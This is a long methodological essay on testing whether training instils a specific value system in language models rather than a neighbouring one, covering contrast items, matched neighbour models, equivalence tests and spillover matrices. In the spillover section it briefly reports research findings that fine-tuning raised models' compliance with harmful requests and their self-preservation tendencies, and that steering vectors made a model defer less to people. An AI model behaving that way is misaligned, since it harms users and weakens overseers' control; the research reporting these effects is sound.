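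### The dispute over sacrificial dilemmas

Moral psychologists have long faced this problem. In a sacrificial dilemma, a person can save several people only by harming someone else. In the best-known case, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Researchers commonly labelled accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the theory that people should impartially maximise everyone's welfare. They labelled refusing it "deontological", after theories that forbid certain acts, such as killing, even when the results would be better.

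*‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) argues that someone may accept sacrificing one person to save others because they have little aversion to harming people. *Sidetracked by trolleys* adds that utilitarianism and egoism both reject conventional moral rules, although they are otherwise opposed. Egoism can therefore be a neighbour of utilitarianism on these questions, much as patriotism and a concern for affordability fitted the same cheese preferences.

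In Kahane and colleagues' first study, of 194 American adults, acceptance of the sacrifice correlated with psychopathic traits (*r* = 0.29) and with leniency toward business misconduct such as padding an expense account (*r* = 0.25). In a second study, of 283 adults, those who accepted more sacrifices said they would give slightly less of a $100 bonus to charity (*r* = −0.12). The link with giving was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits, but it did not become positive. These correlations are small, but if the dilemmas measured impartial concern for others, people who accepted more sacrifices should have been more willing to give.

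#### Process dissociation

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) introduced a method for separating the two tendencies by adding dilemmas in which both favour the same answer. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes one pair of dilemmas. In the incongruent version, a driver can avoid a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman. Concern for outcomes favours swerving, while aversion to causing harm opposes it. In the congruent version, a group of children stands in the old woman's place, so both tendencies oppose swerving.

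The model assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability *U*. If not, the person follows an aversion to harm with probability *D*. If neither tendency operates, the person accepts the harm. This gives

P(reject harm | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by (1 − *U*) gives *D*:

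*U* = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

*D* = P(reject harm | incongruent) ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose Anna and Ben each reject the harm in 40% of incongruent dilemmas. The traditional score uses only these dilemmas, so it is the same for both. On congruent dilemmas, Anna rejects the harm 90% of the time and Ben only 50%. Anna's *U* is therefore 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her *D* is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Ben's *U* is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and his *D* is 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44. Anna cares a good deal about both outcomes and harm, and Ben cares less about both.

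In Conway and Gawronski's experiments, extra mental load reduced *U* without affecting *D*, and a manipulation to increase empathy raised *D* without affecting *U*. These results support the claim that the two numbers reflect different processes.

#### The replies

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, used process dissociation to re-examine Kahane and colleagues' findings. They reproduced many of the findings with the conventional score, but with process dissociation they found that antisocial traits went with a lower *D*, not a higher *U*. This supports the suspicion that people may accept a sacrifice because they have little aversion to harm, but it also suggests that responses to the dilemmas reflect some genuine concern for outcomes, which the conventional score obscures.

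The two groups also define "utilitarian" differently. Conway and colleagues call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motive. They found that philosophers who identify as utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to accept the sacrifice. But as the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* on moral dilemmas notes, other people may accept it for different reasons. Validating an item for a value test therefore takes more than agreement from known followers of the target. The developer also needs to find out who else would give that answer.

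One response is to measure the components of a value system separately. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* distinguishes between impartial concern for everyone and a permissive attitude toward harming some people to benefit others. It cites evidence that people who donate a kidney to a stranger, an extreme example of impartial concern, tend to have more empathy than others.

Process dissociation also has problems. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, tested it with simulations and 1,010 participants. They found that the scores were too unreliable for comparing individuals, and that some correlations cited in the method's favour appeared even in random data. The formulas also give equal weight to very unequal dilemmas, from the car accident to killing the young Hitler. Averages across many people are less affected by unreliable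 scores, but a developer comparing two models may have no such average, and should check that different halves of the test give similar results.

*Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) describes a simpler flaw in the standard dilemmas. The utilitarian answer always requires action, so a general reluctance to act looks like deontology. Newer designs include cases in which the moral rule requires action. Similarly, if the social-democratic answer to every contrast item is to reject a state takeover, a model that is wary of any drastic measure will appear social-democratic. Version (b) of the water-company question guards against this because the social democrat supports the takeover in that version.

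Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also let some participants skip a dilemma. These participants skipped more often when norms and consequences conflicted, and they were more confident in the answers they gave than participants who had to choose. Forced choices can therefore add arbitrary answers to a test. A developer can reduce this by letting a model say that it cannot choose and counting that as a separate response.

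### Consistency is a different property

Some benchmarks present both sides of an issue without testing which value system a model has learned. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why sweatshops do workers more harm than good, and the second asks it to explain why they are a necessary part of economic development. A judge rates the agreement between the two responses from −2 to 2. The benchmark score is the average rating, rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 100.

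A model that argues for whichever side the prompt suggests scores near 0, and one that keeps the same position scores near 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 68.8 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.5. A model also gets full marks for refusing both prompts, which Claude 3.5 Haiku did on 15% of the pairs.

Gupta and colleagues intended the score to be neutral between value systems. A consistent social democrat, democratic socialist or libertarian could score 100, so a high score is not evidence that a model has learned any one of these value systems. *VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes consistency from correctness. In its tests, models wrote examples that complied with or violated a principle, then judged them without seeing the original instruction. Qwen3-14B's judgments matched its intended labels 93% of the time, but only 68% when compliant and violating examples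 were weighted equally, because just 9% of its examples were violations. A test could overstate how well a model matches the target in the same way if the target's answer is nearly always yes.

Paired framings can still improve a test of specificity. The developer can write two versions of each contrast item, one favouring the target's answer and one favouring the neighbour's. A model that just agrees with the wording will then give one answer of each kind, so agreeing will not raise its score.

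### How contrast items fail

The wording of an item may reveal the intended answer. Gardner and colleagues cite a dataset in which a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in pairs where it did, so a model could use them as clues. In a political test, phrases such as "common ownership" and "mixed economy" could also be clues, and a model that had learned only which phrases belong to which ideology would pass. The water-company item reduces this risk because its two versions have the same possible answers and differ only in the facts about fines.

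Items may also be too close to the training text. If a social-democratic training document argues for fining water companies, a correct answer may show only that the model remembers the argument. Zhang and colleagues varied the details of their scenarios partly to guard against memorised keywords, but new details help little if the underlying argument is familiar. The developer should write items on issues that appear in neither system's training data. If only the social-democratic documents discuss water companies, the model trained on them may differ from its neighbour only because it knows more about the subject.

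Extreme items create a different problem, because the untrained model may answer them as a caricature of the ideology. A question about abolishing all private property could appear to separate the two ideologies well if the model plays a revolutionary when told to answer as a democratic socialist. Many real democratic socialists would reject the proposal. If role-playing gives figures of 90% and 10% for the two ideologies on an item, but the true figures are 60% and 40%, the information falls from 1.76 nats to 0.08. The developer would then need about 37 such items on average instead of two. People who hold each view should therefore answer the draft items, and the developer should use their answers to correct *p* and *q*.

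## Comparing with a model given the neighbouring values in the same way

Even with good contrast items, the developer still has to choose a model to compare the trained model with. A comparison with the untrained model cannot show how much of the gain would also have come from training on a neighbouring value system, so the developer needs a matched neighbour model, which is given the neighbouring values in the same way.

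In the invented example, the developer trains a second copy of the original model on the same number of texts, but written from the standpoint of democratic socialism. This copy gains 27 points on the social-democracy test and 29 on the democratic-socialism test.

| Gain over the untrained model | Social-democracy test | Democratic-socialism test |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on social democracy | 30 | 26 |
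| Model trained on democratic socialism | 27 | 29 |

On each test, the model trained for it is 3 points ahead of the other. The average of the two leads is the specificity of the pair:

specificity = (30 − 27 + 29 − 26) ÷ 2 = 3 points

The developer could therefore have obtained 27 of the original 30 points by training the model on the neighbouring ideology instead.

Averaging the difference between the two tests for each model gives the same result. The social-democratic model gained 30 − 26 = 4 points more on its own test than on the other, and the democratic-socialist model gained 29 − 27 = 2 points more on its own. The average is again 3, because both calculations add and subtract the same four numbers. The earlier estimate of 4 points was slightly too high because scores on the social-democracy test are easier to raise. The two models gained an average of 28.5 points on that test and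 27.5 on the other. The developer could not have known about this difference from one model.

### Why shared effects cancel

Suppose training on any firm political opinions adds 15 points to the social-democracy score. Both models' scores include those 15 points, so they cancel out when the developer subtracts 27 from 30. The score of a model trained on neutral text would not include them, so subtracting it would leave the 15 points in the result.

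Random steering vectors have the same weakness when used as controls. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors that make a model perform a particular task with other vectors of equal size. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random one only 0.175, but three non-random comparison vectors had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. With only the random control, the effect would have wrongly looked selective. In a Llama model, the effect was selective, since the intended vector reached 0.824 and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.085.

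Shared effects cancel completely only if they are equally strong in both models. Xu and Sun show what happens otherwise, using a simple model in which each gain has a general part and sometimes a specific part:

gain = strength of the intervention × sensitivity of the test + specific effect

The specific effect appears only when a model takes the test for its own target. Suppose there is no specific effect, but social-democratic training has a strength of 1 and democratic-socialist training has a strength of 0.9, perhaps because its texts are less emphatic. If the social-democratic test has a sensitivity of 30 and the democratic-socialist test has a sensitivity of 28, the social-democratic model gains 30 points on the first test and 28 on the second, while the democratic-socialist model gains 27 and 25.2.

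On the social-democracy test alone, the social-democratic model is 3 points ahead, as in the original example, although it has learned nothing specific. On the other test, the democratic-socialist model is 2.8 points behind, so the average specificity is only 0.1. In general, the error in the average is half the product of the two differences, here (1 − 0.9) × (30 − 28) ÷ 2. The developer should therefore test both models on both value systems, not just on the target.

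### What has to match

Both models should start from the same original model and be trained with the same settings on the same number of examples, of similar length and on similar subjects. One way to match the examples is to write every training document twice, once from each standpoint.

The subject matter of the examples can matter more than the values being compared. Xu and Sun built steering vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics from two collections of moral dilemmas. Vectors for the two theories had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.90, depending on the model. Vectors for the same theory built from different collections were less alike, at 0.65 to 0.82. If they had built the Kantian vector from one collection and the utilitarian vector from the other, much of the difference between them would have come from the dilemmas.

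Trained models can have matched controls too. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to avoid risking the resources they control. Each model learned to act as though a written description of a risk-averse character were always in its instructions. The researchers also trained models on three control descriptions. In the two Qwen models, a measure of preference coherence fell after risk-averse training, but no more than it did in the controls. A comparison with the original models alone would have made this look like an effect of risk aversion. The risk-averse models also preferred immediate rewards more strongly than the originals did, but that comparison can't show whether risk aversion was the cause or whether any character training would have had the same effect.

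### The competing-target test

In October 2026, Xu and Sun formalised the two-model comparison for steering vectors and called it the competing-target test. They applied it to Kantian deontology, a rule-based theory, and act utilitarianism, in which only an act's effects on welfare matter. Supporters of both theories may refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats a person merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce welfare overall. Xu and Sun therefore score the reasons in an answer rather than the decision.

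The researchers used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They built each theory's vector from 64 moral dilemmas by contrasting an instruction that named and defined the theory with a neutral one that asked only for a decision with reasons. Two other ways of calculating the vector produced almost the same direction. They then applied each vector while the model answered eight new dilemmas, and later repeated the main comparison on 24 more.

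Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer against both theories. For each theory, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the moral standard used, its application to the situation and how well it supported the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score between 0 and 1. An answer earned no credit for just naming a theory or reaching its usual verdict.

Xu and Sun calculated specificity as in the two-model example, with the Kantian and utilitarian vectors in place of the two trained models. They decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the judge's scale, would be too small to be useful. As a positive control, a comparison that should succeed if the test works, they instructed the models directly to apply each theory.

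| Result on all 32 new dilemmas | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of direct instructions with definitions | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Specificity of steering vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper 95% bound for the vectors | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Pairs of steered answers with identical text | 5% | 8% | 33% |

Instructions separated the theories by about 0.75 to 1 point throughout the study, so the models could tell the theories apart and the judge could detect the difference. The vectors barely separated them. The main experiment tested three ways of building the vectors at two strengths in each model, and the separation fell below the margin in all 18 combinations.

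One dilemma concerns a teacher who suspects a student of cheating. Without steering, the OLMo model's answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. An instruction to reason as a Kantian changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.00, respectively. With either steering vector, both scores stayed at 0.83 and the answer still appealed in general terms to fairness and school policy.

The identical answers are useful evidence because no judge could score them differently. In the Llama and OLMo models, nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors changed it in the same way. In the Qwen model, most of them matched the unsteered answer, so neither vector changed it.

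#### The part that the vectors share

The geometry of the vectors helps to explain the result. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part, which is their average, and a specific part, which is half the difference between them. For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity *c*, the specific part's share of the squared length is

specific share = (1 − *c*) ÷ 2

Similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 give 5% and 7.5%, within the 5–8% range that Xu and Sun report. The shared part closely resembles the effect of asking a model to apply an ethical theory without saying which one. Vectors for three other theories, including Aristotle's virtue ethics, also contain the shared part.

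Steering vectors failed to separate the ethical theories, but they can separate concepts that have less in common. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had cosine similarities of only 0.2 to 0.5. At twice their natural strength (the average change in activations that the instruction itself produces), their specificity was 0.22 to 0.28 in the three models, or 25% to 40% of what direct instructions achieved for tone.

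A developer who needs a vector for one theory can keep the specific part and discard the rest. At their natural strength, vectors built this way recovered only about a tenth of the effect of directly instructing the model to apply the theory, no more than a random vector did. At higher strengths, they recovered a quarter to four tenths of that effect without an unacceptable loss of quality.

#### How far the result goes

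The main experiment used weak vectors, at most a sixth to a half of their natural strength. In 14 of the 15 cases that Xu and Sun checked, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12. Two vectors that barely change the scores will always look interchangeable, so the later experiments at one and two times the natural strength are more informative.

Most of the stronger pairs were also below the margin or gave an unclear result, but a few reached it. In the OLMo model, two pairs had specificities of 0.12 and 0.14, and adding vectors at three layers at once gave 0.16. In the Llama model, one pair reached 0.09 at a later layer. These were all at most about a sixth of the effect of direct instructions. In the pairs with specificities of 0.12 and 0.14, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, but the Kantian vector lowered it more. The vectors are therefore largely but not perfectly interchangeable.

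These experiments also show why the test needs to compare two vectors. Even a random vector tended to lower the utilitarian score and leave the Kantian score unchanged. A researcher who tested only a Kantian vector could have mistaken this drift for a sign that the vector had instilled Kantian reasoning. In the competing-target test, both vectors produce the drift, so it cancels out when they are compared.

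The judge is a weaker part of the study. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored some of the same answers. Its utilitarian scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.43 to 0.68, but its Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. If the judges are poor at identifying Kantian reasoning, their scores could miss a small difference between the vectors. The two sets of scores still led to the same conclusion about every vector setting that both judges scored in the main experiment, and both showed that direct instructions separated the theories.

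The result may not apply to larger models or other ways of instilling values, though some evidence suggests that the problem with vectors also occurs in larger models. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors, each meant to change one trait of a 35-billion-parameter model. All five mainly made the model act more and defer less. The persistence vector, for example, had an effect of 0.52 standard deviations on persistence and 1.29 on autonomy. The vectors' effects still differed in some ways. The autonomy vector often led the model to run code, while the tool-use vector mostly led it to search the web.

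Fine-tuning may separate neighbouring theories better than adding one vector does, because it can change a model in more complicated ways. Xu and Sun's result is a good reason to run the comparison on a fine-tuned model, but it does not predict the outcome, because they did not test fine-tuned models.

### Deciding whether a model is specific

A developer who finds no significant difference between two models cannot conclude from this that they learned the same values. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, in another context, that a small enough evaluation will never detect a difference. To claim that there is no useful specificity, the developer needs an equivalence test, which can rule out differences larger than a margin chosen in advance.

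The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the difference is at or above the margin and the other against the possibility that it is at or below the negative of the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between these two limits. Xu and Sun tested only the upper limit, which is enough for their purpose because a vector that favoured the wrong theory would be no more useful.

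A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. Over all 32 dilemmas, the 95% interval for the Llama vectors ran from 0.006 to 0.037. This interval excludes zero, so the vectors probably differ slightly, but it lies well below the margin of 0.083.

The opposite claim, that a model did learn something specific, needs a test that starts by assuming it did not. Coston developed one for predictive algorithms in January 2026. It assumes that the algorithm predicts an unintended outcome at least as well as the intended one, a property called indiscriminance. The test rescales the predictions separately for each outcome, then compares the errors case by case. If the errors on the unintended outcome are significantly larger, the algorithm passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

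In one of Coston's examples, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission-test scores and earlier grades. The test compared how well its predictions fitted three measures of academic success with how well they fitted gender and race. The model passed for gender but failed for race, because for 91% of the students its predictions fitted race better than any of the academic measures.

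Without the rescaling, the model would have passed. About half the students had above-median grades, but 93% were white, so the raw predictions matched race poorly just because they were too low. A values test can go wrong in the same way if social democrats would answer yes to half the questions and democratic socialists to nearly all of them. A model that tends to answer no, whatever the question, would then appear closer to social democracy. Writing questions so that both groups would answer yes about equally often reduces this risk.

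The developer can apply both kinds of test to the specificity calculated from two trained models. Suppose a specificity below 5 points would be too small to matter. The 90% confidence interval then leads to one of five conclusions.

| 90% interval for specificity | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 5 | The training had a useful specific effect |
| Above 0 but extending past 5 | There was a specific effect, but it may be too small to matter |
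| Entirely between 0 and 5 | There was a specific effect, and it is too small to matter |
| Includes 0 and ends below 5 | There was no useful specific effect |
| Includes 0 and extends past 5 | The study cannot tell |

This rule is stricter than Xu and Sun's, which requires the estimate to reach the margin but only requires the lower end of the interval to exceed zero. Their Llama result of 0.09 nearly qualified as fully specific under that rule, even though its interval ran from 0.03 to 0.16 and the true value could easily be below the margin.

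Some researchers avoid choosing a margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), for example, reports the smallest margin its data could rule out. Readers can then apply their own standards, but someone still has to decide how much specificity the intended use requires.

A positive control helps with that decision. The developer can instruct the untrained model to answer as a social democrat and then as a democratic socialist, and calculate the specificity of the two instructions. If it is 40 points, the trained models' 3 points are a small part of what the test can detect. If it is 6, the test contains too few contrast items, and 3 points is half of what deliberate imitation achieves.

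Testing several neighbours raises the risk that a test will succeed by chance. In another of Coston's examples, COMPAS, a risk score used in US criminal justice, had a *p*-value of 0.0255 in the test for race. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a standard correction for running two tests lowered the threshold to 0.025, so Coston treated the result as inconclusive. A developer who tests five neighbours and reports any that can be distinguished from the model needs a similar correction. The developer doesn't need one to claim that the model differs from all five, because every test has to succeed.

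### Why one training run is not enough

Asking more questions makes the comparison between two particular models more precise. But the developer wants to know whether social-democratic training generally has a different effect from democratic-socialist training, and two models provide only one example of each. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, uses the term pseudoreplication for counting repeated observations of one unit as independent. It recommends doing at least ten runs, reducing each to one number, and calculating the statistics from those numbers. Testing the same model at several points during training doesn't help, because these checkpoints are repeated measurements of one run, which is how *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them.

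The questions are a sample too, since the developer could have chosen other issues on which the ideologies disagree. The uncertainty in specificity therefore has two sources:

standard error = √(variance between runs ÷ number of runs + variance between questions ÷ number of questions)

A "run" here means one pair of models, one trained on each ideology. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points between runs and 20 points between questions. With one run and 100 questions, the standard error is √(16 + 4), or 4.5 points. Using 400 questions reduces it only to 4.1, but five runs on the same 100 questions reduce it to 2.7.

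#### What a 3-point gap means

In the original example, suppose each of the four gains varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, independently of the others. The specificity of one pair then also has a standard deviation of 4 points, because √(4 × 4²) ÷ 2 = 4. The table shows what an average specificity of 3 points would mean after different numbers of runs, if there are enough questions that they add negligible variation.

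| Pairs of models trained | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.6 to 9.6 | The study cannot tell |
| 5 | −0.8 to 6.8 | The study cannot tell |
| 11 | 0.8 to 5.2 | There was a specific effect, but it may be too small to matter |
| 25 | 1.6 to 4.4 | There was a specific effect, and it is too small to matter |

A 3-point gap from a single pair is therefore compatible with no specificity and with nearly twice the useful minimum. One pair can't show how much runs vary, so the 4-point variation used to calculate that interval had to come from elsewhere. If the true specificity is 3 points, a study with 11 pairs would rule out zero about three times in four.

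The developer may need fewer runs if a model's two scores rise and fall together. A run that pushes a model further left will probably raise both scores, and this shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.75 between the scores, the standard deviation of the specificity falls from 4 points to 2, and about a quarter as many runs give the same precision. It is therefore better to measure the variation in specificity directly than to infer it from the separate scores.

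A variation of 4 points is realistic. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of survey answers typical of Democrats and Republicans. They repeated the training with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and tested the models on questions where the two parties' majority answers differ. The percentage of partisan answers that matched the Democrats typically varied between seeds by 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and training method, with a median of 3.3.

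Other studies have found larger differences between individual runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same fine-tuning, depending only on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored about 76 and a third scored 68.7. That gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method in the study. A single bad run like this could create or hide a 3-point gap, and it is hard to detect with only two or three repetitions.

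Cost is the main reason for using fewer runs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) relies mostly on single models because retraining costs much more than extra testing. In one check, its researchers repeated the final fine-tuning several times from the same partly trained model. This is a sensible way to save money, but it cannot show how much the results would vary if the earlier stage were repeated too. Liu and colleagues likewise kept the training examples fixed, so their figures leave out the variation that comes from writing different examples. A developer who wants to claim that an ideology produced the difference, and not one particular set of texts about it, should write new texts for at least some of the runs.

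## Measuring how far a change in one value moves the others

The comparison of two trained models used four gains in score. A developer with several neighbouring value systems to test can extend it to a cross-evaluation matrix, a table with one row for each value system instilled and one column for each value system tested. Each cell holds the change in score from the untrained model. The diagonal cells contain the gains on the intended targets, and the others contain spillover, the change in a value that the intervention did not target.

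The matrix below extends the invented example to five ideologies and adds a model trained on neutral text.

| Model trained on | Social democracy test | Democratic socialism test | Social liberalism test | Green politics test | Libertarianism test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social democracy | 30 | 26 | 22 | 20 | −15 |
| Democratic socialism | 27 | 29 | 17 | 21 | −20 |
| Social liberalism | 23 | 16 | 28 | 18 | −4 |
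| Green politics | 21 | 22 | 18 | 31 | −12 |
| Libertarianism | −14 | −18 | −3 | −10 | 33 |
| Neutral text | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

As before, the specificity of a pair comes from four cells, two on the diagonal and two off it. Social democracy has a specificity of 3 points when paired with democratic socialism, 6.5 with social liberalism, 10 with green politics and 46 with libertarianism.

### The nearest gap and the average gap

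A developer who has trained only the social-democratic model has only the first row. One way to summarise it is to subtract the average of the other gains from the gain on the target:

average gap = 30 − (26 + 22 + 20 − 15) ÷ 4 = 16.75 points

Another is to subtract only the gain on the nearest neighbour:

nearest gap = 30 − 26 = 4 points

The average gap is about four times as large, mainly because of libertarianism. Without libertarianism, the average would be 7.3 points. With a second right-wing ideology whose score also fell by 15 points, it would be 22.4. The model is the same each time, so a developer can make it look more specific by adding ideologies that nobody would confuse with the target. The nearest gap doesn't change when such ideologies are added, which makes it the better headline figure. The developer should publish the whole row beside it.

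An average can also hide side effects, because rises and falls cancel out. If one neighbour gained 15 points and another lost 15, the average spillover would be zero. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this. In the first row, that average is 20.75 points.

Choosing the nearest neighbour in advance also avoids a bias, because the smallest of several measured gaps tends to be smaller than the true gap. If ten neighbours were all truly 10 points behind the target, and each measured gap had an independent standard error of 4 points, the smallest measured gap would average about 3.8 points. An unexpectedly small gap is a good reason to train that neighbour again and retest it before treating the gap as a result.

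Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, provide a small matrix of measured effects between values. They gave a model a persona for each of four values and asked it 20 questions about climate change. A judge scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the answers emphasised each value. The table shows how the scores differed from those under a neutral instruction.

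| Persona | Accuracy | Technology and economics | Social justice | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Technology and economics | −1.00 | 2.55 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Social justice | −0.75 | −0.40 | 2.80 | 0.90 |
| Future generations | −0.80 | −0.65 | 0.05 | 2.80 |

For the social-justice persona, the average gap is 2.88 points and the nearest gap is 1.90. This persona also raised the emphasis on future generations by 0.90, while the future-generations persona raised social justice by only 0.05. With 20 questions, that difference could be partly noise, but a larger study found many similar asymmetries.

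### Spillover across 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues built matrices for 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and adherence to each of three ethical theories. They instilled each trait using up to four methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded high scores on the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, so there were 240 runs, one for each usable combination of trait, method and model.

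They define the spillover from a target trait A to another trait B as

*S*(A → B) = score for B after instilling A − score for B in the original model

A judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The score is then

score for B = average over questions of ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) ÷ *σ*, where *q* = (rating + 0.5) ÷ 101

The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, where ratings have little room to move. Before the division by *σ*, a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.40 and a rise from 89 to 99 as 2.14. The divisor *σ* is the standard deviation of these logarithms for trait B, across all the questions and all the models changed by the same method. Dividing by *σ* puts the columns on a similar scale, so a trait whose ratings vary widely doesn't dominate every row.

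Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 runs that moved their target by less than 0.2 on this scale, and added 21 successful runs that lowered a trait instead of raising it. In the resulting 237 runs, the median ratio of the average size of the off-target changes to the on-target change was 0.27. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 when they looked separately at each method and kind of model. Runs that moved the target further also tended to produce more spillover (*ρ* = 0.45), so two interventions can be compared fairly only if they move the target by similar amounts.

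The ratio of 0.27 is closer to an average gap than to a nearest gap, because each run's figure averages 23 other traits, many of which have little to do with the target. It therefore doesn't establish that most training is fairly specific. The same calculation for the invented social-democratic model gives 20.75 ÷ 30, or 0.69, because three of its four comparison systems are close neighbours. Neither ratio measures how well a model separates the target from the nearest other trait or system.

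#### Which traits move together

Hunter and colleagues used factor analysis to find clusters of traits that rise and fall together. They treated the changed versions of each model as a population and included 19 traits, leaving out five about matters such as taste and reasoning style. Before the analysis, they subtracted the average spillover for each method so that changes common to every run could not create a cluster.

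Three clusters appeared in all three models and accounted for about half of the variation:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness at the opposite end
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics

The clusters matched closely across models. On a scale where 1 means identical, every cluster scored at least 0.92, while shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. The number of clusters is less certain. A standard test supported three clusters in two of the models and four in Nemotron, but only one or two when limited to the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait.

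Virtue ethics clustered with agreeableness and rule-based ethics with honesty, while utilitarianism was only weakly connected to any cluster. In the competing-target test, by contrast, steering vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics had almost the same effect. The two studies used different interventions and tests, so the contrast is a reason to build a new matrix for each method rather than reuse one from another method.

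The clusters also differ from what we would expect from human psychology. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but fine-tuning on cooperation lowered agreeableness by 0.52 and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. Across all fine-tuning runs, predictions based on correlations between traits in people matched the measured spillover only moderately (*ρ* = 0.32). A developer who tests only the traits that a theory links to the trained one could miss the largest side effects. For example, training a model to say that it is sentient raised its tendency toward self-preservation by 1.10.

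#### Why half a matrix is not enough

Spillover was not symmetrical, so a developer can't train half the models and infer the other half of the matrix from the results. Fine-tuning on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Across pairs of values, the effect of A on B correlated only weakly with the effect of B on A after fine-tuning (*ρ* = 0.18), and more strongly after reinforcement learning (*ρ* = 0.56).

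Some asymmetry is inevitable, because a trait already near the top of its scale can hardly rise further. Hunter and colleagues tried to allow for this by excluding cells where the limit made a near-zero effect uninformative, but the fine-tuning matrices were still far from symmetrical. A developer therefore has to train the neighbouring value as well as test for it.

### Drift and the neutral control

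To estimate drift, the part of the spillover that appears whatever the target, Hunter and colleagues averaged the rest of each cell's column:

drift in B = average of *S*(A′ → B) over the other targets A′, leaving out A and B

This estimate does not depend on what A is, yet it had a correlation of 0.58 with the spillover from fine-tuning. Giving the same model a system prompt for the trait predicted the spillover equally well. The best predictor was the spillover from the same fine-tuning in the other two models, at 0.71, although part of that agreement may come from drift that the models share. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts had a lower correlation, about 0.35, and the models' forecasts about themselves had the lowest, 0.24.

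In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model care less about the user (−0.99), claim to be sentient more often (0.72) and comply more readily with harmful requests (0.56). Across the 24 traits, the direction of the drift closely matched the difference between this model and its base version (*ρ* = 0.88). Fine-tuning may therefore undo some of the training that turned the base model into an assistant. If that training also taught the model to avoid taking sides, almost any fine-tuning could make it sound more political.

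Hunter and colleagues also measured drift with a neutral control, training three copies of each model on data in the same format that was meant to elicit nothing in particular. The control mostly shifted these three traits in the same directions but by much less (−0.34 for care about the user and 0.15 for each of the other two). Across all traits and models, its effects correlated with drift at 0.46. Subtracting the neutral model's scores would remove only a fifth to a third of the drift in these three traits.

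Averaging the column has the opposite weakness, because it can count real similarities between values as drift. In the invented matrix, the estimate of drift on the democratic-socialism test depends heavily on the method:

| How the developer estimates drift | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
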